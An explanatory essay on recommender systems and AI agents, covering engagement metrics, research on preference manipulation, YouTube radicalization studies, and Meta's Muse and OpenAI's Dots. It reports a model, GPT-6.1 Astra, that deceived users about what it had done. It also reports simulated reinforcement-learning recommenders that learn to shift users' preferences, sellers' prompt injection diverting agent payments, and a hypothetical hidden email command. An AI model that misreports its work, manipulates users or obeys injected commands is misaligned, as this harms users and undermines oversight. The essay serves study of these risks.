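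It is less certain that surveys help keep users. Several companies told the workshop that at least one of their survey predictions correlated with long-term use, but others did not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. Many of their other findings come from company employees or leaked documents, and companies have little reason to publicize tests that went badly. Still, the workshop's findings suggest that engagement remains dominant because it is plentiful and quick to measure, and because it usually predicts whether people return.

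### How large is the gap, and for whom?

The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. In the Twitter audit, people liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, while Allcott and colleagues attributed almost a third of social media use to poor self-control. Both findings can be true, because a person may be happy to see each of 14 videos and still wish she had stopped after five. Surveys about single posts cannot detect that regret.

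The gap between what people get and what they want is close to zero on average for individual posts, but moderate for political ones. The gap is large for time spent, though nobody has separated the part due to ranking from the part due to phones, friends and habit. The gap in values is small on average, and clearer for Democrats on X than for Republicans. That difference between the parties may depend on who posts most on X and whom people argue with, so it could change on another service or in another year.

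Changes in ranking rarely have a measurable effect on broader outcomes such as well-being. Cunningham and colleagues put the usual effect at less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its change to "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in general well-being between those who had the new ranking and those who had kept the old one for six months. But these experiments change the feeds of some individuals while everyone else keeps posting as before, so they don't measure any harm that comes from writers and politicians adapting to the ranking, which Facebook's staff had worried about.

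Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. An average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users and no change for the rest. Diet videos are harmless to most viewers, but a feed full of them could be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, who may watch every one to the end. Researchers have described a change to YouTube's recommender system that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users with the most of it, instead of lowering the average.

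## Do recommender systems narrow or change what people want?

A survey about a post measures what people want on the day they answer. The designers of software agents in the 1990s mostly assumed that people's wants were already formed and that an agent would not change them. Critics of recommender systems often claim that the systems narrow or change what people want, but they tend to combine three claims that need different evidence.

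A woman who reads about politics, gardening and football might find that her feed stops showing her gardening articles. Or the feed might keep showing all three subjects while she opens only the football articles. In both cases she may still like gardening as much as ever. A third possibility is that after a year of using the feed she no longer cares about gardening. Pattie Maes's warning of "tunnel vision" was mainly about the first possibility, in which the feed stops showing a subject.

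### Narrower feeds and narrower choices

Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared what a mobile news app recommended with what its readers opened in the first half of 2026. One of Park's measures of narrowness squares each category's share and adds the results. Someone who divides her reading equally among four categories scores 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and someone who reads only one scores 1. A single click always scores 1, so readers with few clicks look narrow by chance. To correct for this, Park repeatedly sampled each reader's recommendations, each time taking as many as the reader had clicks.

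Among the 251 readers with enough data, clicks still scored 0.082 higher than recommendations, meaning that these readers chose a narrower range of articles than the app's recommendation lists offered. But only about 11% of the clicks were on an article from that day's list, against 9% expected by chance. Readers also found articles through headlines, category tabs and search, so the app influenced their choices in ways the lists don't capture.

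A much larger experiment found that better recommendations slightly widened what people watched. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) studied 8.5 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept an old version of the recommender system, and the other received every update. The updates reduced the concentration of viewing on popular titles by 1.2%, and the average subscriber played 1.2% more distinct titles. Most of the gain went to moderately popular titles, and the least popular half gained almost nothing.

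Six Netflix employees wrote the paper. Their experiment compared a recommender system with a slightly older one, so it can't show what people would watch without recommendations. Playing more titles also doesn't necessarily mean watching a wider variety, because a subscriber may just be watching more thrillers.

On X, ranking's effect on political variety depended on the user. Gauthier and colleagues found that conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts in Democrats' ranked feeds, compared with 5.4% in their chronological ones, so ranking made Democrats' feeds a little less one-sided. For Republicans and independents, the conservative share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%. But ranking also promoted political activists, especially those on the user's own side. These results don't support a general rule that recommender systems narrow what people see.

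### From recommendation to retraining

A recommender system can still narrow a feed without anyone intending it, because it learns from behaviour that its own recommendations have influenced. The process is a loop:

1. The system predicts how a user will respond to each item and shows her the items with the best predictions.
2. She responds to those items, and has no chance to respond to the rest.
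3. The service records her responses.
4. The service retrains the system on the new records, which changes its predictions.
5. The system uses the new predictions to select the next items.

Suppose a user would click on half of all cooking videos and half of all astronomy videos. A very simple system shows her two of each, and from then on shows only the topic with more clicks. With a probability of 10/16, one topic gets more clicks and the other disappears from her feed, although she likes both equally. If astronomy disappears, her record looks like that of someone who cares only about cooking, and each new click seems to confirm it. Real systems reduce this problem by exploring, which means sometimes showing items whose appeal is uncertain.

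Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, traced such a loop on a large short-video service. To reduce night-time use, the service raised the ranking of videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest. It did this between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, this group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks afterward.

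Luo and colleagues think the service had been showing some users too few celebrity videos for it to learn that they liked them. The campaign provided that evidence, and the system kept recommending similar videos after it was retrained. On this reading, the system detected a taste that these users already had.

The experiment gives good evidence that the campaign changed later recommendations. It is harder to establish that the taste existed beforehand, because someone who acquired it that week could leave much the same viewing record.

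Viewers may not know their own tastes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), a theoretical paper, models people as learning their preferences from what they have already consumed. If every thriller a viewer has seen starred the same actor, she can't tell whether she likes thrillers or the actor. A varied feed would help her find out, but a narrow one could leave her mistaken about her taste.

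A service's overall figures can also make it look as though people have changed when only the mix of users has. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) gives the example of a media outlet that publishes inflammatory material, which may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. The average reader then becomes more extreme, even though no individual's views have changed.

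### Stuart Russell's argument

The loop doesn't require planning. A short-sighted system picks whatever is most likely to get a response now, and any effect on the user's later tastes is accidental. But a company can use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over many steps. The effect of today's video on next month's clicks then counts towards the reward.

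A recommender system could get more clicks by making its users easier to predict. Suppose a feed shows one item a day, and a user clicks only if the item is on the topic she wants that day. If she is equally likely to want politics or football, even a system that knows these odds exactly can expect a click on only half of days. If she comes to want politics on 90% of days, the system can get a click on 90% of days by always showing politics, without any improvement in its methods.

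Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, popularized this argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell wrote that the way to maximize clicks is to change users' preferences so that they become more predictable, rather than to show users what they already like. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the software may push people towards extremes. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) quotes the passage in which Russell treats the user's mind as the environment that the software learns to change.

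Ashton and Franklin presented their work at an AI safety workshop and said it began with this passage. Russell also co-wrote one of the main technical papers on the problem. The example probably appealed to alignment researchers because it is a concrete case of a general concern, that a system with a simple goal may reach it in a harmful way nobody intended. The system doesn't need to be very intelligent or understand what a mind is to do this.

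The argument holds only if the system plans over many steps, its recommendations can change people, the changed people bring in more reward, and training finds a way to do this. YouTube's 2016 system estimated the viewing time from each impression so, as described, it did not plan ahead. YouTube, Meta and others have since worked on reinforcement learning for recommendations.

Extreme videos may also get more clicks immediately, in which case a system that maximizes only immediate clicks would recommend them too. A feed full of extreme videos is therefore not evidence that the system recommends them to change users' preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, distinguish the two cases by definition. A system exploits "user tampering" if it makes a recommendation that it would not have learned to make in a world where recommendations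 had no effect on users' preferences. Outsiders can't easily apply this test to a commercial service, but researchers can in a simulation.

### What happens with simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation in which a system makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the others. Drawing on studies in which exposure to opposing views made people more polarized, they programmed the users so that posts from the other side gradually raised their chance of clicking on posts from their own side, up to 75%.

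Suppose that ten right-wing posts are enough to bring this user to the limit. If the system shows her only left-wing posts, the expected number of clicks is 30 × 0.4 = 12. If it starts with ten right-wing posts, the expected number is 10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.75 = 16. Only a system that plans ahead would start this way, because she is less likely to click on each of those ten posts than on a left-wing one.

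The reinforcement learning system found this strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side the user was on. In the second quarter it showed her mainly posts from the other side, and for the rest of the session mainly posts from her own. It had no way to polarize centrists in this simulation.

A crude alternative earned similar rewards by choosing sources at random for the first ten posts and then staying with the most successful one. Kasirzadeh and Evans found it worrying that training still repeatedly led to manipulation. But the similar rewards also suggest that a company might lose little by ruling out manipulation.

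*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), which Russell wrote with Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and others, describes an attempt to measure and limit such changes. In its simulation, a user's taste is a direction on a circle, and an item suits her better the closer it lies to that direction. Her taste gradually moves towards what she expects the system to show her. Users whose tastes lie in some parts of the circle choose less randomly, so a system earns more by moving users' tastes there.

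Carroll and colleagues scored the items each user chose by the user's taste at the time, by their taste at the start, and by the taste they would have developed if the recommendations had been random, which the researchers called the "natural" shift. They also trained a system to maximize all three scores together, which penalized it for moving users' tastes too far.

| System | Taste at the time | Taste at the start | Taste after random recommendations |
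|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning system got the most engagement of the three, but its recommendations had close to zero value when judged by what users wanted at the start. The short-sighted system also changed what users wanted, though less. The penalty largely corrected the problem but cut engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though a company that earns money from engagement might disagree.

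A real company can't see its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a second program to infer tastes from past choices and used it to train the penalized system. The three scores totaled 15.52, nearly as good as the 16.05 they got with direct access to the simulated users. The method still requires an at least nearly correct account of how tastes lead to choices.

These experiments show that a recommender system can learn to change simulated users if those users are designed to change in ways that help it meet its objective. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a planning system would act on an incentive to change users, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. Using language models to simulate users doesn't settle whether real people would change in the same way. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users saw only action and horror films, and later tended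 to rate those genres higher. The models may have been reproducing what people write about growing to like familiar things.

### What happened to real users

YouTube has been the main test case for the claim that recommendations radicalize people. Many researchers used automated accounts that followed its recommendations, others recorded what real people watched, and their conclusions differed. In reviewing this work, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023) cites one audit with 100,000 automated accounts that found YouTube directed right-wing users to extreme videos, and other studies that linked extreme viewing to people's existing attitudes and subscriptions. Neither method shows what the same person would have watched if she had ignored the recommendations or only followed them.

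Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took the viewing histories of 125 people, most of them consumers of far-right videos, and had four automated accounts watch the same 60 videos from each history. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed the recommendations by fixed rules, such as always playing the "up next" video.

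On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the account that copied the person. The difference was small for people who watched centrist videos and largest for those who watched the most far-right videos. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations nearly vanished from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

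This is strong evidence that YouTube was not, on average, pulling these viewers further towards extremes. It applies to desktop viewing after 2019, when YouTube changed its system to recommend less of what it called borderline content. The experiment separates the current influence of recommendations from a viewer's current tastes, but it treats whatever she went on to watch as her own preference. If earlier recommendations had helped to form that preference, the experiment would count their effect as part of it.

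To find out whether recommendations change attitudes, researchers have to assign different recommendations to different people. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a copy of YouTube's interface with real videos on subjects such as gun control and the minimum wage. After each video, some people got a balanced choice of what to watch next, while others got mostly videos from the same side as the last one.

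In the 2023 version's experiments, the slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had little or no effect on their opinions about the issues or their feelings towards the other party. People can evidently watch a narrower range of videos without changing their views, at least for a while. Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the experiments can't rule out effects that build up over years.

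The longer experiments on Facebook and Instagram described in the previous section also found no effect on polarization. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, reports that removing reshared posts from people's feeds did not make their opinions less polarized.

The clearest evidence of a lasting change comes from the seven-week experiment on X. Among people who had used the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. Gauthier and colleagues also found that posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the chronological feeds of people who had switched than in those of people who had not, because of the accounts they now followed.

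Following an account is better evidence than a click that someone wants its posts, but some of these people may have discovered accounts they would always have liked. Their political opinions also moved, but an opinion about the war in Ukraine is different from a wish to read about it. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably, which makes it easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. The experiment doesn't show that people became easier to predict, or that changing them improved the performance of X's software, so it gives little support to Russell's argument in particular.

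Small average effects could still matter on a very large service. Paul reports in *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* that about 247 million Americans regularly use YouTube. If its recommendations radicalized one in 10,000 of them, that would be nearly 25,000 people, and none of these experiments could have detected the effect.

### When is a change harmful?

Planning to change what someone wants can't be wrong in itself. A music teacher may choose a piece this week because of what it will help a pupil enjoy next year. The teacher would choose differently if lessons had no effect on the pupil's tastes, so a system that behaved this way would meet Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of tampering.

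One difference between teaching and recommending is that the pupil asked for lessons. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that people also have preferences about how their preferences change. They usually welcome changes that they start themselves by learning or trying things. Manipulation happens without their permission, whether or not they know about it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) likewise distinguishes permissible change from manipulation. Permission seems a better test than secrecy, since a feed that makes people want to gamble would not become acceptable just because the company announced it. But people can't give specific permission for changes that nobody foresees, and a feed may already have influenced the people who give permission.

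Another approach is to limit how far and how fast a system may change people. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring the change against a baseline, which in education might be the effect of a human tutor. Such a limit would catch a feed that turned someone into a keen gambler within a month, but might miss one that took three years. It could also penalize a feed that quickly changed someone's mind with good evidence. The results depend heavily on the baseline. Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations to represent natural change, but randomly selected videos still reflect what people upload, and they influence viewers too.

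*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* suggests removing a system's incentive to change people, without giving it an incentive to keep them the same. People could still change their minds because of something they saw, and nobody would have to decide in advance which changes are good. However, the short-sighted system in Carroll's simulation changed its users even though it did not plan to.

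*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways to define what a system should aim for when it can change what people want. Each either may permit undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. For example, a system that always follows a user's current wishes could keep showing her betting videos once she has come to like betting. One that follows only a user's original wishes would have to keep offering a music pupil the songs she liked before her first lesson.

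## What do today's visions of AI assistants assume about users and owners?

Mark Zuckerberg has promised an AI assistant that would help change its users in ways they want, much as a music teacher changes a pupil. In a public letter of 30 July 2025, he announced that Meta would bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone, PPC Land reported. (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people.) He wanted it to help its users reach their goals and "grow to become the person you aspire to be", according to Field in The Verge. Such an assistant would have to know which changes its user would welcome.

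### Four visions of an assistant

In *AI is about to completely change how you use computers* (2023), Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates defined an agent as software that responds to everyday language and does many different tasks "based on its knowledge of the user". Gates had written about agents in a 1995 book and thought AI had only recently made them practical. Fortune (2023) reported that he expected software to change completely within five years. According to NEWS.am's *How will the new stage of evolution of AI technologies change*, an agent would remember its user's activities and recognize her intentions so that it could make suggestions before she asked.

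Gates thought advertisers would support some agents but users would pay for most of them, which would give companies a reason to make agents work for their users. Nicholas Negroponte had made much the same argument about a reader who pays for ten well-chosen pages. Gates also left several questions open, including who owns the data a user shares with her agent, whether the police can use the agent as evidence against her, and who picks its values. *Bill Gates on why AI agents are better than Clippy* includes some of them. As VentureBeat pointed out, he did not mention his own financial stake in personal AI.

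In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), Zuckerberg wrote that, within legal and safety limits, an agent should share "a person's goals and values, not our company's". He argued that people won't trust an agent with sensitive tasks if it acts against their interests. He concluded that once billions of people use and scrutinize such agents, their makers will have solved the problem of aligning them with individuals' interests.

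The premise is sensible, but the conclusion doesn't follow. An average of 3.64 billion people already use Meta's apps every day, according to Veiga, and people can keep returning to a feed they partly regret using. Scrutiny helps only where users can see what went wrong. A user will notice if her agent books the wrong flight, but she may never learn that it left out a cheaper one.

Meta's own agent, Muse, became available on 8 September 2026, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026), though Veiga puts the launch in August. Muse can browse the web, send email, book travel and negotiate. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that learns from conversations and can act on a detail its user mentioned only once. For example, it might turn a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a shopping list.

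Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, explained the purpose of Muse in a post that Reece (2026) quotes in *Muse's mission*. "Most people never say what they want", Wang wrote. They want to eat better, open a bakery or spend more time with their families, but they rarely get to express it. An agent for such people has to infer much of what they want from what they do, but it can also ask them, which gives it an advantage over video feeds and other systems that learned from clicks.

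OpenAI announced its agents, called Dots, on 29 September. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) tell the user to give her dot a goal, connect the apps it needs and define what it may do on its own. The dot works on its own computer in the cloud and brings her the results to review. At first, only people on OpenAI's more expensive plans could use one. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday".

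| Vision | Whom it serves | How it learns | Who pays | What the user can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates, 2023 | The user, especially if she pays | Remembers her activities | Mostly users, he predicted | Left open |
| Zuckerberg, 2025–26 | The user, within legal and safety limits | Not explained | Nobody for a basic version; users bid for more computing power | Not explained |
| Muse, 2026 | The user | Conversations and connected apps | Sellers, and some subscribers | A record of what it has done and plans to do |
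| Dots, 2026 | The user, who sets the goal | Conversations and connected apps | Subscribers | Its cloud computer and its results |

### Rules against seeking engagement

Developers have also written down how their products should treat a user's attention. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT's goal was not "to hold your attention, but to help you use it well". OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It also paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are still a measure of engagement, though a better one than time spent.

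OpenAI calls its Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The 2025 versions bar the model from adopting revenue or upselling for OpenAI as a goal of its own. OpenAI published another update on 29 October 2026.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, deals with engagement more directly. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because Claude adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled to. The constitution accepts reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". For instance, someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but someone who has said she wants to learn probably does.

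OpenAI and Anthropic both design their assistants to answer to others besides the user. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then the instructions of developers who build products on its models, then the user's. Anthropic generally gives its own instructions the most trust, then those of the businesses that deploy Claude, then the user's. Both companies protect the user from some abuses. A business may restrict Claude to questions about cooking, but it may not turn Claude against the people it is talking to, and Claude should always tell them what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. This is a more honest account of the arrangement than the butler metaphor, and it drops the assumption that an agent answers only to its user.

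All of these documents state intentions. The companies use their rules in training, so the rules probably have some effect, but a rule for the model doesn't govern the rest of the product. Shipper (2026) reports in *Vibe Check* that ChatGPT now recommends developers' apps during conversations to help users find them. That feature is a recommender system, and somebody has to decide what it maximizes. Since late October, Dots have also been able to text some users without being asked. A model could follow every rule in the Model Spec while its owner timed those messages to bring people back. The best evidence of what a company actually does would be the measures it consults before launching a change. For Facebook and YouTube, such evidence came out largely through leaks and lawsuits.

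### Advertisements and commissions

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and the next month it began the test in the United States with people on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. It promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from the answers and keep conversations private from advertisers. It also said that it did not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. If OpenAI keeps these promises, advertisers can't buy a recommendation in an answer. But OpenAI still earns more when people have more conversations where it can show advertisements.

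The separation matters because people are bad at noticing advertisements inside an answer. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that put personalized product advertisements in its replies. They gave 179 people a version with unlabelled advertisements, labelled advertisements or none. Participants had trouble detecting the advertisements, and rated the replies with unlabelled ones more highly. Once they learned what the chatbot had been doing, they found it manipulative and intrusive. A company that relied on ratings of individual answers would therefore have seen no reason to remove the advertisements.

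Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of advertisements and of product placements that users hadn't asked for. It gave the example of a user who mentions sleeping badly, where an assistant that carries advertisements has a reason to consider whether the conversation could lead to a sale, instead of just exploring the causes. Charging users avoids that conflict but can create a smaller one, because a company that sells larger usage allowances benefits when people use the assistant more.

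Meta has different advertising rules for different assistants. Facebook's privacy policy of December 2025 lets the company collect people's prompts to its AI features, the replies and the actions they request, and use them to personalize advertisements (Naidu, 2025, *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*). The linguist Emily Bender told Fortune (2025) that the obvious next concern was whether a chatbot would nudge people to disclose things that made them easier to target. For Muse, by contrast, Meta promises not to share conversations, or data in the user's virtual machine, with its advertising systems. It also says Muse contains no advertising (The Next Web, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). The promise about data does not cover what a shop may tell Meta about a sale, and many shops already report purchases to measure how well their advertisements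 work.

Meta plans to make money from Muse by charging businesses what Zuckerberg called "a small fee from transactions" when it helps them complete a sale. Reece welcomed the change because a social network funded by advertising will always put engagement first. Muse's revenue would not depend on keeping people talking, which makes it more like the early agents than like Facebook.

But a commission also rewards a proxy, which is how much the user spends. Suppose a user's dishwasher breaks. A local repairer would fix it for $80 and pay Meta nothing, while a new machine would cost $600 and bring Meta a 3% fee, or $18. Meta earns more if she replaces it, even if she would be better off with the repair.

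According to Osmonbekov, Zuckerberg said that Meta earns "several hundreds of dollars annually" from each American user of its apps and that he expects Muse to earn even more per user. Muse's average purchase is over $200. If the fee were 2%, Meta would need $15,000 of purchases to earn $300 from one user in a year, or 75 purchases of $200. At 5%, it would need 30 such purchases. To meet Zuckerberg's expectation, Meta will have to charge a larger fee than "small" suggests, get people to buy a great deal through Muse, or earn much of the revenue from subscriptions.

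A fee could also affect when an agent makes suggestions nobody has asked for, as Muse does. Suppose an unwanted suggestion harms the user by 0.6 and a wanted one benefits her by 0.2. Under Eric Horvitz's rule, an agent that works only for her should be at least 75% sure she wants a suggestion before it interrupts. If its owner counts a fee worth another 0.2 as part of the benefit, the threshold falls to 0.6/(0.4 + 0.6), or 60%. The user would get more suggestions, and a larger share of them would be unwelcome. Meta has an incentive to make Muse work this way, but has not said that it does.

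The fee has some merit as a signal of what the user wants. Meta gets nothing unless she approves a purchase with her own money, which is much better evidence that she wants something than watching a video to the end. If all sellers pay the same rate, Meta gains from more expensive goods but has no reason to favour one shop over another. But if a shop can offer a higher rate to appear first, the fee becomes a payment for advertising. Osmonbekov notes that delegating the search to Muse gives Meta more influence over which sellers people find.

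Users who pay may also get better agents than those who don't. In his essay, Zuckerberg says it would be unfair if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but that the world would be fairer than it is today if everyone had one. PPC Land points out that he does not consider the case in between, in which access is broad but unequal. That case seems the most likely if people bid against each other for computing power. When two agents negotiate the price of a used car, the side with the better agent may well get the better deal.

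### Shops that turn agents away

A shop can refuse to deal with an agent, as several did with BargainFinder in the 1990s. Amazon had blocked Muse by 1 October 2026, according to the investor newsletter *Why Muse May Never Need Ads* (MBI Deep Dives, 2026). Other companies responded with their own AI. DoorDash introduced an agent that takes food orders by text message, and Airbnb added AI search.

Amazon had already sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an agent that can shop on Amazon from inside a customer's account. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and of breaking computer fraud laws. Perplexity replied that a user's agent should have the same permissions as the user, and that Amazon wanted people to keep seeing its advertisements. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco, Maxine Chesney,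 found strong evidence that the agent entered accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. She ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. An appeals court put that order on hold later that month.

The judge's distinction matters for every personal agent, because if a customer's permission is not enough, the shop decides which agents may act for her. Amazon has reasons to want to know when it is dealing with software, since agents can make mistaken orders and leak passwords. But its safety argument would be easier to accept if it didn't also offer Buy for Me, its own agent, which buys from other companies' sites.

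Meta hopes to avoid such fights by working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a standard called the Personal Agent Protocol, which would let a customer's agent deal with a shop's agent instead of clicking through a website. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, admitted that adoption "will likely be uneven", because some businesses fear losing their relationship with customers. A common standard could make agents safer and give small shops the same access to buyers as large ones. It would also let Meta help write the rules that its competitors' agents follow when they shop. The details are worth watching because the Open Profiling Standard of 1997 lost its most useful part on the way to becoming official.

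### How easily sellers can steer a shopping agent

Even an agent with a loyal owner must deal with sellers who want to influence it. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University built a simulated market of 100 customers and 300 businesses to measure how well agents cope. Each customer had an agent that searched for a service, such as a restaurant meal, and exchanged messages with the agents of some of the businesses. The customer's agent then chose an offer and paid. The researchers scored the result as the value of what the customer got minus the price.

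The best models came close to the best possible result when the search gave them exactly the right businesses to consider, but they did considerably worse with more realistic searches. All of the models also tended to accept the first acceptable offer, which gave sellers 10 to 30 times as much advantage from speed as from quality. A seller can exploit this weakness just by answering first, without deceiving anyone.

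The researchers then let some sellers cheat. A seller might invent awards, claim thousands of happy customers or warn about the dangers of its competitors. It might also use prompt injection, which means hiding commands in a text so that an AI model follows them as if they came from its user. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these tactics, but GPT-4o sent all of its customers' payments to the cheating sellers when they used prompt injection. Both models are now old, and newer ones may resist better. The difference between them suggests that a user's protection depends heavily on which model her assistant runs on, something few shoppers can judge.

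Sellers can also influence agents without breaking any rules. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had AI models shop in a mock online store and randomly varied each product's position, price, ratings and labels. The models favoured products in the top row, but the preferred column differed between models. They were less likely to choose a product labelled "sponsored" and more likely to choose one endorsed by the store. When another AI model made small changes to a product's description to suit these preferences, the product could gain a substantial share of the market.

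Jaron Lanier's "counter-agent agencies" would do this work. The penalty for sponsored products is good news for shoppers because it suggests the models were not simply favoring what advertisers paid to promote. The reward for endorsements is less reassuring because the store gives out the endorsements and could sell them.

### What the user can read and correct

ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, was fairly similar to the file of weighted words that Newt's readers could edit. A picture published by OpenAI shows it as a searchable list of personal details, such as the user's work and interests.

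In June 2026 OpenAI began to roll out Dreaming, a system that draws on past conversations and automatically updates what ChatGPT remembers. It should save users the trouble of telling ChatGPT what to remember. But Caswell reports in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* that OpenAI acknowledges users can't see everything the system has put together.

Deleting a fact may not be enough either. Suppose someone has asked an assistant about baby food, night feeds and prams, and it notes that she has a baby. If she deletes the note but the assistant can still access the conversations, it can infer this again. Muse's users can tell it to "forget" specific things it has learned, but it is harder for them to check whether it also forgets what it inferred from those things.

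Companies now show users more of what agents do than of what they believe. Meta says Muse keeps a complete record of its actions and plans. According to 字母榜's *一文速览OpenAI DevDay，欢迎来到Agent时代* (2026), a user can look at her dot's cloud computer at any time and see what the dot is working on. This is more than most programs of the 1990s offered, and Donald Norman would have approved, because he wanted people to be able to trace and undo an agent's actions. Such a record can show a user that her agent bought a certain pair of shoes, but to learn why it passed over another pair, she would need a truthful account of its reasons from the agent.

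Users can't assume that an agent will report its actions accurately. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. OpenAI found the problem in time to build Dots on the earlier GPT-6 Astra instead. This is a good reason to have separate software record what an agent does, so that the agent cannot leave things out.

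### What a mistake costs now

An unwanted Usenet article wasted a few seconds of a reader's time, but an agent that can buy, send and negotiate can do its user much more harm. Companies have nonetheless loosened the limits on agents quickly. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's first ChatGPT agent, in 2025, asked permission before buying anything and refused tasks such as banking. OpenAI also switched off the agent's memory at launch, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. By October 2026, a dot kept one memory across the app and text messages, and could continue several projects while its user did something else.

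Memory and access make an agent more useful, but they also make prompt injection more dangerous. Someone could send the user an email with a hidden command to forward her bank statements. An agent that can only read her mail might be fooled but could do little harm, while one that can also send mail could forward the statements. OpenAI lists its safeguards for the ChatGPT agent, including confirmations and a mode that requires the user to watch it work on certain sites, and concedes that they don't eliminate all risks.

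Meta added a second agent, Sentinel, which must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. The user chooses whether Muse may only read her email or also send it. Muse never sees her passwords or card numbers, and it checks with her before sensitive actions. This is a serious attempt to limit the harm from mistakes, and it is similar to how Pattie Maes gave her mail agent a separate threshold for each action.

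A purchase is also easier to reverse than a disclosure of private information. Stripe's payment service covers Muse's purchases for loss and damage, and offers free returns on eligible items. But an agent can't undo an email that told an employer about a job interview, or a negotiation in which it revealed how badly its user needed the money. Alan Kay expected agents to spread quickly only where people can easily undo mistakes. Shopping is the most common use of Muse so far, which fits his prediction fairly well.

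Asking the user for approval works less well as agents get better, because users are less alert when mistakes are rare. Suppose an agent asks about 50 actions a month, and one in 100 is wrong. The user will see a mistake once every two months on average, after approving 99 sensible requests. By then she may well be tapping "yes" without reading.

### Agents that work for the user against the platforms

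Some philosophers and computer scientists want to give people agents that the big platforms don't control. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) argue for this in *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation*. They object that existing recommender systems encourage mass surveillance, concentrate power in a few companies, interpret behaviour narrowly and weaken people's control over their own attention. A language model could instead take instructions in ordinary words. A user might ask for serious reporting about Ukraine, her friends' news and nothing designed to make her furious, and the agent would look for content that fits.

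This would remove the need to guess from clicks, because the agent could ask what she wants and why. It would also work without a record of everything she had watched. If following her stated wishes meant she saw less anger but also less content from the other political side, as in the Twitter audit, the agent could explain the trade-off and let her choose.

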